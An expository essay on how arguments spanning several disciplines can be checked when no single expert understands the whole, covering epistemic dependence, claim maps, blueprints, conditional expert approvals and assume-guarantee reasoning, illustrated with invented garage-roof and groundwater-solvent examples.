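# Checking arguments that span several disciplines when no single expert can follow the whole

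## Why some arguments are beyond any single expert

Many questions in science, medicine and public policy need results from more than one discipline. Predicting how many homes a river will flood over the next fifty years, for example, requires a rainfall forecast, a model of the river and a guess about where people will build. Each specialist can judge their own part of such an argument, but usually nobody can judge all of it. People have long coped by dividing the work and relying on one another's results. AI systems that draw on many fields in a single argument make the problem worse, because anyone who wants to act on the conclusion has to find out whether anybody has checked the argument and what checking it would involve.

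Suppose a family wants a garden on the flat roof of its garage. A gardener works out that the plants need ten centimetres of soil, which weighs 120 kilograms per square metre. A structural engineer works out that the roof can carry 150, so the family concludes that the garden is safe. This argument has two *fragments*, parts that each lie within one discipline and that a specialist in it can judge. It also has a *seam*, a step that feeds a result from one fragment into another or combines results from both. The seam here is the comparison of 120 with 150. Both specialists' figures are correct, but the gardener's is for dry soil. After a week of rain the same soil weighs about 180 kilograms per square metre, which overloads the roof.

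An *end-to-end check* examines every claim in an argument and every step connecting them, up to the conclusion. One person could do this for the garage, since an engineer can learn in an afternoon what wet soil weighs. Other arguments have fragments that each take years of training to judge, and nobody has the training for all of them.

### Knowing through other people

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) points out that people believe many things for which they have no evidence themselves, such as that smoking causes lung cancer or that relativity physics is correct. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. Suppose person B has no evidence for a proposition p, but has good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe p. On Hardwig's view that can be enough, even if B could never carry out, assess or even follow A's inquiry. If it were not enough,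 most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

B's reasons, though, bear on whether A knows what she is talking about, and in Hardwig's view they are not evidence for p. The case for p is no stronger after B hears about A's evidence than before, and a chain of such appeals has to end with somebody who holds the evidence. B can ask a third expert whether A is competent, but that only lengthens the chain. Some philosophers would say that a reliable expert's word does count as evidence for p. Hardwig grants that this is open to dispute and says that most of his argument holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's. Anyone who has a set of expert approvals is in B's position.

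Researchers depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how often high-energy light produces charmed particles (short-lived particles that contain a charm quark). William Bugg, one of the physicists, told him that building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five geographical groups to go through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. One group of 40 people spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data.

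Many of the paper's 99 authors could not have said where a given number in it came from. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither party could have built the apparatus. It would not have helped if one gifted person had learned everything and repeated the work alone, since Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years.

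Hardwig reduces cases like this to a chain of five people. A has established m, and B has established n. C accepts m from A and works out that o follows from m. D accepts n from B and o from C, and works out that n and o together imply p. E accepts p from D. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence for p, which raises the question of whether anyone knows p.

Hardwig takes two answers seriously, though each has a drawback. D and E may know p "vicariously", without possessing the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or the five of them may know p together though none of them knows it alone, so D can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader but hints that the second answer may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower has evidence and understands it. He also mentions a third option, denying that such research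 yields knowledge at all, but finds it very unattractive. He returned to the subject in 1991, and Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) starts from the cases in both papers to explain how belief on trust can amount to knowledge.

Both answers require someone to know that each step holds, and for anyone who has to get an argument checked, this matters more than the choice between them. Hardwig stipulates that C knows o follows from m, and that D knows p follows from n and o. When the people in the chain work in different disciplines, these steps connect the disciplines. If A knew m and B knew n but everyone merely assumed that the rest followed, neither answer would give an individual or the group knowledge of p.

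### Questions that belong to several fields

Hardwig's 99 authors shared a discipline. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) considers the harder case of questions that span several. He counts a person as an expert in a field only if she has enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He calls a question "hybridized" if people answer it by combining evidence, techniques or both from two or more fields. His example is what caused the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, a question to which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all contribute. An expert in one of those fields who confidently answers the whole question is usually "trespassing", Ballantyne's term for passing judgment in a field where one lacks the evidence, the skills or both.

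Ballantyne thinks that most trespassers have two honourable options. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion, but few people do this. The other is to retreat to a narrower question that belongs to their own field alone. Anyone who wants to divide an argument among reviewers hopes to do the same. This works only if the big question splits into single-field questions, and Ballantyne is doubtful that it does. A metaphysician might give up judging whether people are free and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism, which sounds like pure metaphysics. But experimental work on people's intuitions about free will also bears on that question, as does work on laws of nature in the philosophy of science. Some hybridized questions may still split, and the garage roof question splits well enough,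 but the free will example shows that a narrower question can seem to belong to one discipline when it does not.

Ballantyne's reading of the psychology of learning gives little reason to think that a clever generalist could do the whole job. He describes a study in which historians and high school students explained the Battle of Lexington from fragmentary and inconsistent documents. Specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other subjects and then the students, so some skill carries over to a neighbouring subject. Skill carries over less well between more distant subjects. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle with a medical story failed to solve the same puzzle when the experimenters retold it as a story about warfare. Ballantyne concludes that an outsider should doubt her own judgment in a new field until she has a track record there.

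Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that a justified trespasser also needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Even on their view, a physicist who learns something from an engineer's part of an argument is still some way from being able to check the whole.

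Much therefore depends on how well one person can assess another's work. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, Wagenknecht (2014) distinguishes two kinds of dependence, drawing on field observation of scientists as well as theory. A scientist depends *opaquely* on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work herself and to assess it in depth. If she has that expertise but relies on the colleague anyway, perhaps to save time, her dependence is *translucent*. In many real cases she has some of the expertise, and her dependence falls between the two.

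Jebeile (2018), in *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity*, distinguishes translucent from opaque dependence on a colleague's work. Dependence is translucent when a scientist has the training to judge for herself what a colleague's photographs or measurements show, though she must still assume that the colleague performed the experiment correctly. It is opaque when she cannot assess what she receives. Jebeile applies the distinction to the Herschel space telescope, whose data passed through a mission operations centre, a science centre and instrument control centres before astronomers processed them again for their own purposes. No one could have had all the expertise for that sequence. Jebeile argues that opaque dependence is the least desirable kind in such a chain, because the recipient will rely on any error in what she receives and pass it on.

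When one discipline relies on a result from another, the specialist who supplies the result often cannot judge how the other field uses it, and the specialist who receives it often cannot judge how it was produced. People who know one field well and the other a little are probably the most likely to notice when a number has taken on a different meaning in the second field.

Ballantyne suggests that a trespasser, an expert who judges questions outside her own field, may gain something like permission to do so by working with a colleague from the other field. If the colleague checks the answer against what she knows and it sounds right to her, the answer is apparently more reasonable than it was. He admits that this raises an old difficulty, because the trespasser lacks the expertise to tell whether her colleague represents the other field fairly. The remedy also requires that such a colleague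 exists.

### When an AI system writes the argument

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) predicts that future AI systems will produce solutions too technical or too cross-disciplinary for any single human to verify comprehensively. A specialist can often still rule something out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Ruling out one of four possible answers helps, but a person who guesses among the remaining three is still wrong two times out of three. Yin and his colleagues pool many such verdicts to estimate how often a system answers correctly over a whole set of questions. A reader checking a single argument can learn from this estimate roughly how reliable its source is, but not whether the argument holds.

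AI systems already write long research reports. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in a run, and cites a paper or a piece of code for every statement in its reports. A reader can therefore trace any statement to its source. How well she can assess the source depends on her training, just as it does for a scientist who opens a colleague's notebook. The citation turns opaque dependence into translucent dependence only for a reader who already has the relevant expertise.

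The larger difference is how the parts were combined. Only a few of the 99 physicists wrote their paper. Bugg says they were the ones who understood most about the data, and Hardwig adds that even they need not have understood the whole experiment. But they circulated a draft, the other authors corrected it, and the team then met to argue over the analysis techniques and how to make the work clear to other physicists. People who understood different parts had to agree on how those parts fitted together, and they could later explain themselves to a critic or to one another. An AI-written report may have no such people behind it. A scientist gave Kosmos its objective and data, and its software agents then shared results through a "world model", a structured store of findings that the system updates as it goes. This process did not require anyone who, like C or D, knew that the step connecting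 the parts held.

The difference between human teams and AI systems here can be overstated. Many human authors cannot explain the paper they signed, others forget what they once understood, and whether anyone in a large collaboration answers for the whole is a separate question. A careful user of an AI system may also go through the report with colleagues from each field before signing it, and then there are people who can answer for it. But readers may not be able to tell from the text whether she did.

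Philosophers disagree about whether science's reliance on opaque AI raises a problem of trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the common view that scientists must trust one another when they rely on work they do not understand, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. She argues that an AI application whose workings nobody understands is not such an agent, and that no human can take proper responsibility for those workings. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust between agents but thinks that developers can be responsible for opaque systems. He notes that purely human research also leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen in the journal *Synthese*, denies that relying on an opaque system requires trust,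 and offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample.

Laboratories can check AlphaFold2's predictions by measuring the structures of proteins. Few arguments that span several fields can be checked against a measurement like this, but a reader can inspect their written steps more easily than the inside of a neural network. If a neural network wrote the argument, a reader who can verify each step does not need to know how the network works. The difficulty is that some steps belong to disciplines outside her training. Even with every line in front of her, she may still depend opaquely, in Wagenknecht's sense, on whoever or whatever wrote those steps.

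In some respects, an AI system is easier to question than the physicists. Nobody can gather 99 authors to explain one number, but a reader can ask the system about any step at any time, have it restate the step in the terms of her own field, and ask what would follow if an assumption failed. A specialist who suspects a gap in her own part of the argument can keep asking until she is satisfied on grounds she can assess, which a document alone doesn't allow.

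The gain is smaller where disciplines meet. Suppose a toxicologist asks why a report feeds her dose estimate into an economic model the way it does. Part of the answer will be economics, in which she is a layman. Hardwig says that a layman who cross-examines an expert may hit on a devastating objection, but only someone with the expertise can tell that it is one. If the toxicologist lets the system rule on her objection, she relies on the competence she set out to check. If she takes the answer to an economist, he has the same difficulty with the toxicology, so the two of them have to work out the connection together, as the physicists did in their meeting.

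The system's explanation of a step may also differ from whatever led it to that step. This is often harmless, because whether a justification is sound doesn't depend on where it came from. It matters when the reader has to take the answer on trust, for example about which alternatives the system tried and dropped. Questioning the system also helps only those who know what to ask. The engineer on the garage roof would have had to wonder whether the soil was dry, and a fluent answer may make people less likely to wonder about such things. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature*, warns that people who trust AI tools to overcome their own cognitive limits can come to believe that they understand more than they do.

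The reader will probably, and reasonably, turn to specialists. She can ask a gardener to check the claims about the soil and an engineer to check the claims about the roof, and each can competently and honestly approve them. If a competent specialist has approved every part of an argument, what does that establish about the conclusion?

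## Breaking the argument into claims and finding an expert for each

Before specialists can approve the parts of an argument, somebody has to decide what the parts are. This was easy for the garage roof, but a long report may mix three fields in one paragraph, leave assumptions unstated and use a number from one field in another without comment. Anyone who wants such a report checked needs a *claim map*, a written graph that shows the argument's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and how they support each other.

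In an invented example, an AI system writes a report urging a water utility to build a $90 million treatment plant because an industrial solvent has reached the groundwater. The argument has four parts, and each supplies one figure.

| Fragment | Figure it supplies | What the report calculates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hydrogeology | 50 micrograms of solvent per litre of water | A dose of 0.00143 mg per kg of body weight per day |
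| Toxicology | A lifetime cancer risk of 0.1 per mg/kg/day | A lifetime risk of about 1 in 7,000 |
| Demography | 200,000 people | 28.6 cancer cases |
| Economics | $10 million per case | $286 million |

The dose is calculated for a person who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 2 litres of water a day. The benefit of $286 million is more than three times the cost of the plant. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument has faults that redoing the arithmetic would not reveal.

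### Drawing the map

The first step is to state the conclusion exactly. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018), in *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, call a question well-defined if assessors could, at least in principle, determine the answer in a way that made them certain to agree on it. They suggest naming a study or procedure that would answer the question, then checking the question word by word. Vague words such as "high" should be removed, along with words that contain a policy judgment, such as "safe" or "negligible". "The plant is worth building" is not well-defined by this standard. "A plant costing $90 million would prevent cancer cases worth more than $90 million" is more precise, but it doesn't specify which people or what period it covers. If the report doesn't specify these either, the map should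 record them as open.

Safety engineers, who draw similar maps to argue that a system is safe, are less strict about this. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which sets out a notation for such arguments, allows the top claim "System X is safe" to leave "safe" undefined because the argument underneath shows what the word means. That seems reasonable when one team writes the whole argument. But four specialists reading it separately may each assume a different meaning, so the stricter rule is probably better here.

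The next step is to list the claims that the conclusion depends on. The most reliable way to do this is to work backwards, asking at each stage what reasons there are to believe the claim and what would convince a reader. The $286 million depends on the number of cases and the value of each. The number of cases depends on the risk and the population, the risk depends on the dose and the solvent's potency, and the dose depends on the concentration, body weight and amount of water. The conclusion also depends on two claims that the table leaves out, which are that the plant will remove the solvent and that it will cost $90 million. Someone who only copied out the report's calculations would have missed the claim about removing the solvent.

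The map-maker then attaches evidence, assumptions and definitions to each claim. A reference to evidence should point to the relevant passage, since a specialist who receives a 300-page survey has to guess which part matters. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it, like the 2 litres and the 70 kilograms. A definition fixes the meaning of a term, such as "cancer case", for everyone who uses it.

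Sometimes the evidence does not cover the claim. SCSC recommends looking for more evidence and, if there is none, weakening the claim and revisiting every claim that depends on it. For example, if the survey supported only a range of 20 to 50 micrograms per litre, the benefit would be between $114 million and $286 million. The plant would still pay for itself at the bottom of the range, but by a much smaller margin.

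The fourth step is to draw an arrow from each claim to any claim it supports. The arrows must distinguish claims that are needed together from claims that are each enough alone. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (Park, 2026), a proposal for mapping proofs that does not yet report any findings, puts jointly needed inputs in a single record and gives each alternative route to the same result its own record. The number of cancer cases depends on both the risk and the population, so it loses its support if a reviewer rejects either. If the hydrogeologist had estimated the concentration once from samples and again from a model, a reviewer could reject one estimate and still accept the claim. A map that shows both cases as two arrows pointing at one box hides this difference.

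The map-maker then labels each claim with a discipline to guide the search for experts. The label should describe who could judge the claim, regardless of which chapter of the report it appears in. It should also be narrow, because a toxicologist who has spent her career on snake venom may not be an expert, in Ballantyne's sense, on the cancer risk of a solvent. Some claims will not fit a single label, as Ballantyne's doubts about splitting questions suggest. The map-maker can try to divide such a claim further. If that fails, the claim should have both labels, and specialists from both fields should look at it together.

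A seam is any place where an arrow crosses from one discipline to another. The invented report has three seams. The first converts the hydrogeologist's concentration into a dose, and then uses the toxicologist's figure to convert the dose into a risk. The second multiplies the risk by the demographer's population to get cases, and the third multiplies the cases by the economist's value to get money. The 2 litres and the 70 kilograms are part of the first seam, and each specialist there might assume the other has checked them.

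SCSC addresses a very similar problem in large safety arguments, which consist of modules that different teams may write. An author who supports a claim in one module with a claim from another is asserting that the two modules' contexts and assumptions are consistent. A separate "contract" can record how one claim supports the other and the argument that their contexts agree. Where one discipline uses a number from another, a similar entry should give the number, its units, what the supplying field means by it and what the receiving field needs it to mean. For the garage roof, the entry would have listed "weight of dry soil" as the supplied meaning and "greatest weight the soil can reach" as the needed one, and the family would have seen the problem before buying any plants.

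The last step is to list the claims that no available expert covers. None of the four specialists can say whether the plant will remove the solvent or what it will cost, so the utility needs an engineer. If it can't find one, the conclusion has to include both claims as conditions: the benefit exceeds the cost *if* the plant removes the solvent and costs $90 million. The claim about how much water people drink also belongs on the list if the toxicologist doesn't know that literature, as does any seam where nobody knows enough about both sides.

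### Blueprints

Most reports don't include a map of their argument, so someone has to reconstruct it from the text. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that authors should supply it. In his account, an author has something like a graph in mind and has to turn it into linear prose to write the paper. The author leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list and replaces explicit links with phrases such as "it follows that". Every reader who wants to check the paper then has to rebuild the graph, which the author could have recorded once. When an AI system writes the text, there may never have been a graph behind it.

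This argument is probably stronger when several disciplines are involved. A toxicologist reviewing a toxicology paper can fill in missing steps from what she knows. But to find out what her part of the solvent report has to establish, she must first rebuild the report's argument, which is mostly about other subjects.

Ma's remedy is a *blueprint*, a graph that accompanies the paper and gives every box and arrow a type. Boxes can hold claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions or open questions. A "risk" box holds a reviewer's objection to a particular claim, and a "synthesis" box holds an inference from several premises that support it only when taken together. Arrows can mean that one box supports, expands, contradicts or addresses another, or merely relates to it. Each box also has a status, so a claim can move from "draft" to "stated" to "supported". About a dozen automatic rules warn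 the author about suspicious patterns, such as claims that support one another in a circle, or a claim marked "supported" that has no arrow leading into it, which Ma regards as really an assumption. The standard vocabulary has no way to mark which discipline a box belongs to or where disciplines meet, but users can change it.

The model for this comes from mathematics. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs that software can verify, and a Lean blueprint breaks a long proof into a graph of smaller statements. Terence Tao and his collaborators used one to translate their proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture into Lean, with help from people who were not experts in the subject. Tao remarked on how much "decoupling" this achieved, because contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof, and mathematicians who understood the overall proof did not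 need to know how Lean works. A much larger effort to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on the same kind of graph, according to *LEAP* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes its own blueprints.

A panel of specialists could divide an argument this way, with each person judging one piece. In Lean, the checked pieces add up to a checked whole because the software also checks how they fit together. A lemma has one precise statement, and if a later step uses it in a slightly different sense, Lean rejects the step. Nothing enforces this outside mathematics. Ma acknowledges that general research has no formal standard of proof, so "supported" in his blueprints means only that the author considers the matter settled. A toxicologist can see from a blueprint exactly which claim to judge, but the claim she approves may not be the one the demographer's calculation needs.

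Blueprints are also only a prototype. Ma writes that the hypothesis that they make checking less work "has yet to be fully tested", and he proposes comparing how many errors reviewers find with a blueprint and with an ordinary paper. He also warns that an author can hide the hard part of an argument in one large box, that a dishonest author can fabricate a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose, and that journals might demand blueprints without saving reviewers any time. Interpretive research, such as ethnography, may not fit the format at all.

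Some researchers have started to publish maps of how their claims depend on each other. The code repository for *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, lists the paper's scientific claims. Each entry links to the figures, numbers and code that support the claim and to the other claims it depends on, so a reader can look up everything that would be affected if one result turned out to be wrong.

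### How finely to cut

The map-maker has to decide how large the pieces should be. One reason to make them small is that a specialist asked to approve "the solvent will cause 28.6 cancer cases" may say yes because the toxicology is right, although half of the claim is demography. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a similar recurring error in AI, in which a model failed to split a statement with several parts and then accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts.

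But every cut between fragments adds a connection to check. A set of *n* fragments contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four fragments make six pairs and twelve make 66. Most arguments connect far fewer pairs than that. The solvent report connects only three of its six, and a simple chain of twelve fragments would connect eleven of its 66. Still, somebody has to check that the remaining pairs really are unconnected, because two specialists may have relied on the same survey, for example, without any arrow to show it.

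The text doesn't determine where to split it into claims. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), different methods of splitting short biographies produced between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography on average. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) proposes stopping at claims that are indivisible and that a checker can judge without the surrounding text. This is a sensible aim for checking facts, but it causes a problem in arguments like the solvent report. A hydrogeologist can check in isolation whether the water contains 50 micrograms per litre, but whether that is the right figure for the toxicologist's formula depends on context that the split removed.

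Research on automated fact-checking suggests that splitting claims into smaller pieces does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking claims in small pieces barely changed GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. GPT-4 is now old, but later results are also mixed. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into sub-questions made the verdicts worse, mainly because some of the sub-questions led the model to matters that weren't central to the claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found large gains when every piece came with evidence chosen for that piece and a reliable verdict. The gains shrank or became losses when the evidence was only for the whole claim or the verdicts on the pieces were unreliable.

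All of these experiments tested software on fairly short claims, so they are weak evidence about how human specialists would handle a long argument. The last result probably applies to human specialists too, though. It makes little sense to split a claim unless somebody can find evidence for each piece and a person competent to judge that evidence.

Benford and colleagues allow a chemical risk assessment to be treated as a whole, divided into major parts such as toxicity and exposure, or divided down to every input of a calculation. They suggest separating parts that require different expertise, and recommend separating those with the largest uncertainties. They also want assessors to decide in advance how the parts will combine, and to draw a diagram of it. For the solvent report, this would mean starting with the four disciplines and dividing further only where one specialist can't judge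 a whole part or where much depends on a doubtful figure. Some figures may need more division than others. If the demographer's 200,000 comes straight from a recent census, it may need only one box in the diagram, while the toxicologist's 0.1 might need ten.

### Who draws the map

The AI system that wrote the argument can also draw the map, in minutes and at almost no cost. It can label hundreds of claims, which a person would find tedious, and redraw any part a reader finds unclear. Some automated research systems already keep such a map as they work. In *EviGraph* (2026), an AI reviewer checks that every substantive claim in the draft paper keeps the scope and qualifications it has in a graph of claims and evidence.

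This catches a paper that exaggerates its results, but the reviewer is also instructed to treat the graph as authoritative. If the graph lacks an assumption, this reviewer has no reason to notice the omission. The same problem arises whenever whoever makes an argument also draws its map. An AI system that never considered whether the plant would remove the solvent will probably leave that claim off the map, and four specialists will then approve their parts of the argument without anyone checking the missing claim.

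Someone other than the author is more likely to notice a gap in the argument, particularly if she works backwards from the conclusion before looking at the author's version. She may also misread the argument, since she knows most of its fields only from outside. A second AI system is a cheaper alternative, and machines are fairly good at splitting existing text into claims. *VetScore* (2026), a paper on answers to veterinary questions, manually checked 120 passages that software had split this way and found problems in 11, most of them minor, and no omissions. Five of the problems were slight changes of meaning, which may matter more where the argument passes from one field to another. But the check compared the claims with the text, so it could not reveal claims that the argument needed but the text left out.

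Two maps of the same argument will seldom match. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and Park says researchers still have to test whether different AI models agree. The differences can be useful. If the author's map has one arrow where the independent map has three boxes, a specialist can say whether the extra boxes are unnecessary or are steps the author skipped. Two maps seem worth the trouble for an argument on which $90 million depends. For a smaller decision, it may be enough to have the AI system draw the map and each specialist say what is missing from her part, provided that somebody else looks for missing connections between the parts.

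Part of the work needs no judgment. A simple program can verify that every box has the required entries, that every arrow leads somewhere and that no claim supports itself in a circle. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared such a program with an AI reviewer on 112 correct maps of short texts and 404 copies, each with one structural fault added. The program catches every fault of these kinds by design. The AI reviewer caught nearly all of them, but it also reported faults in 11 of the 112 correct maps, and its verdicts on about 6 percent of the correct maps varied across three runs. These maps had at most ten boxes, and maps used in practice will often be much larger.

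Bąba and Chudziak also had an AI model fill in labels on the maps. Where they gave it a fixed list of permitted labels, it used only those. For one kind of label they asked it only to follow a well-known classification, and it used labels from outside that classification in 24 of the 112 maps. Discipline labels could easily have the same problem. A label as loose as "public health" might cover both the toxicology and the demography in the solvent report, and the map would then not show where the two meet. It is safer to fix the list of disciplines before anyone labels the claims.

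## What a specialist's approval does and does not cover

With a claim map of the solvent report, the water utility can send each specialist the claims in her field. Suppose the toxicologist receives the claim that people who drink the water face a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 7,000, and replies that it is fine. She may mean that the claim is true, that it is true if the report has the dose right (the risk is the dose multiplied by her figure of 0.1), or only that she read it and saw nothing wrong.

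The utility's directors will probably assume that she means the claim is true, but she cannot vouch for that because the dose depends on a groundwater survey she cannot judge. She can approve only the 0.1 outright, since all the evidence for it lies in toxicology. She can give the 1 in 7,000 a *conditional approval*, a statement that a fragment holds if named inputs and assumptions from other fields hold. If she only saw nothing wrong, the utility should record "no objection", which is weaker than either kind of approval.

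The difference between a conditional approval and "no objection" matters when a figure changes. Suppose the hydrogeologist lowers the concentration from 50 to 20 micrograms per litre. The toxicologist's figure of 0.1 still stands. A conditional approval lists the concentration among its inputs, so the utility can see that the risk falls to 1 in 17,500 and that nothing else in her reasoning needs to change. If the utility has only "no objection", it has to ask her again.

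### How much "no objection" is worth

A specialist who finds no errors may have missed one because they weren't looking for it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of experience, to judge an AI system's answers to questions about their own papers. Each expert chose three papers and wrote twelve questions. In the first part of a two-hour session, the experts commented freely on the answers. They then went through a checklist of error types that the researchers had compiled earlier with other experts.

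Without the checklist, all ten experts noticed that the system had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight noticed wrong details. Only one noticed invented citation details, and that was by chance, because the system had got the expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight noticed them. An author is probably the person best placed to spot a false reference to their own paper, yet most of these authors missed such errors until they were told to look.

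The checklist always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from looking twice. The AI system was a small open model that is now well out of date, so the study is weak evidence of how often current systems make such errors, though the things human readers tend to overlook have probably changed less.

Experts also differ in what they notice. In the earlier round, two scientists and a developer of AI models each described what was wrong with the system's 68 answers. They identified 49 kinds of error. Both the scientists and the developer found 20 of these, the scientists alone found 15, and the developer alone found 14. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones. The developer noted that it lacked detail, but the scientist saw that it had left out the main test, which came before the others. Some of the disagreement may be about wording, since two people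 can give the same error different names. The ten later experts also varied in which errors they cared about most, though each was judging different answers. The utility should at least ask a specialist who has no objection what she looked for.

### Asking for a conditional approval

Software engineers have a similar difficulty with large systems. A tool called a model checker can verify a system by going through every state it could be in, but the number of states multiplies with each component until no computer can store them all. Engineers therefore check the components separately. But *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) notes that a component will rarely do its job regardless of what surrounds it. Each check has to assume something about the rest of the system. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, engineers state that assumption for each component,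 along with a guarantee that holds if the assumption does.

*Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning* (Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu) describes a way to verify a system in two steps. The engineer first shows that one component has the desired property in any system that satisfies an assumption A, then shows that the other components satisfy A. Engineers call the second step "discharging" the assumption. Until someone completes it, the proof about the component does not establish that the actual system has the property.

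Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, writes ⟨p⟩ X ⟨q⟩ for the claim that any system which contains X and satisfies p also satisfies q. Two such claims can form a chain:

⟨P₁⟩ X₁ ⟨I⟩ and ⟨I⟩ X₂ ⟨P₂⟩ together give ⟨P₁⟩ X₁ ∥ X₂ ⟨P₂⟩

Here X₁ ∥ X₂ means both components running together. In the solvent report, the statement I could be that people take in 0.00143 milligrams per kilogram per day. One part of the argument derives I from conditions P₁, such as the accuracy of the survey, and the toxicologist derives the risk P₂ from I. The combined result doesn't have to assume I, because the first part guarantees it, but it still depends on P₁, which nobody has shown to hold.

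A specialist can fill in a form that works the same way. The toxicologist's might look like this, with details as invented as the rest of the example:

| Entry | What the toxicologist writes |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The solvent adds a lifetime cancer risk of 0.1 per mg/kg/day swallowed. At the report's dose, the risk is about 1 in 7,000. |
| Verdict | The 0.1 holds. The 1 in 7,000 holds if the conditions below do. |
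| Evidence read | Two animal studies and a study of factory workers, with page numbers. |
| Needed from the hydrogeologist | The average concentration over a lifetime, in water from the tap, for this solvent alone. |
| Needed from somebody else | How much water people drink and what they weigh, averaged over a lifetime. |
| Range | Any average dose up to 0.01 mg/kg/day. |
| Meaning of the result | A cautious upper estimate, for a person who drinks this water all her life. |
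| Not examined | The groundwater survey, the population, the value of a case, and any solvent that people breathe in. |

The "needed" entries are the toxicologist's assumptions. "Range" and "meaning of the result" describe what she guarantees to whoever uses her figure next.

Somebody then has to compare this form with the others. Suppose the hydrogeologist's form lists 50 micrograms per litre as the highest reading in any of twelve wells. The toxicologist needs a lifetime average at the tap, so her condition is not met, even though both specialists have honestly approved their own figures. The utility can ask the hydrogeologist for an average. None of the four specialists guarantees the 2 litres a day or the 70 kilograms, so both remain conditions on the conclusion unless the utility finds someone who can guarantee them.

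Some conditions cannot be verified in advance. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a component can pass every check and still fail in use, because engineers cannot confirm assumptions about its surroundings until they know what those surroundings are. The paper proposes adding a monitor that checks whether the assumptions hold while the program runs. The toxicologist's condition covers the coming decades, so the utility could likewise keep testing the water and reconsider if the concentration drifts.

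Sokolsky and colleagues add that the data may change format between entering the program and reaching the component, so engineers must also verify that an alarm corresponds to a real violation. The utility would have a similar problem if it tested water at the wells, because the toxicologist's condition applies to tap water.

A condition can also be too strict. If the toxicologist approves the risk only for a dose of exactly 0.00143, any revision of the survey cancels her approval. Barringer and colleagues look for the *weakest* assumption, one that restricts the surroundings no more than the property requires. Their software proposes an assumption, tests it, and uses each counterexample to tighten or loosen it. A person could do something similar by asking the toxicologist about other cases, such as a dose ten times as high, a child, or somebody who moves away after five years. An AI system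 could produce dozens of these quickly. They may also reveal conditions she would not have thought to list, and such omissions are probably the most common way for a form like this to fail.

### Approvals that rest on each other

Suppose the town already filters its water, which removes some of the solvent. The hydrogeologist approves the figure of 50 micrograms provided that the toxicologist allows for the filter, and the toxicologist approves the risk provided that the hydrogeologist has done so. A hurried reader might tick off both conditions because each form names the other specialist for the missing step, even though nobody has allowed for the filter.

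Rushby gives an example of the same mistake in software. One program waits until y equals 1 and then sets x to 1. Another waits until x equals 1 and then sets y to 1. Both x and y start at 0. Each program will do its part if the other does, but when they run together they wait for each other forever. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an even simpler case, in which two systems place no restriction on what happens. Each has a certain property assuming the other does, but together they lack it.

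Barringer and colleagues trace a failure of this kind to errors that both components could make but both assumptions rule out. They repair the rule by adding a test that no behaviour of the system can violate both assumptions at once. When two forms cite each other, the utility can similarly ask whether there is a mistake that each specialist has assumed the other avoided. In the example, the utility would find the filter this way.

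Some circular dependencies are harmless. Rushby describes a computer network in which the machines can synchronize their clocks only if they know which machines belong to the group, and can know this only if their clocks agree. This works because each round of synchronization uses the membership from the round before, so the dependencies form a chain back to the first round. Similarly, an economist's forecast of water use could depend on the price of water, which depends on the previous year's use. This is acceptable if somebody has measured the first year's use.

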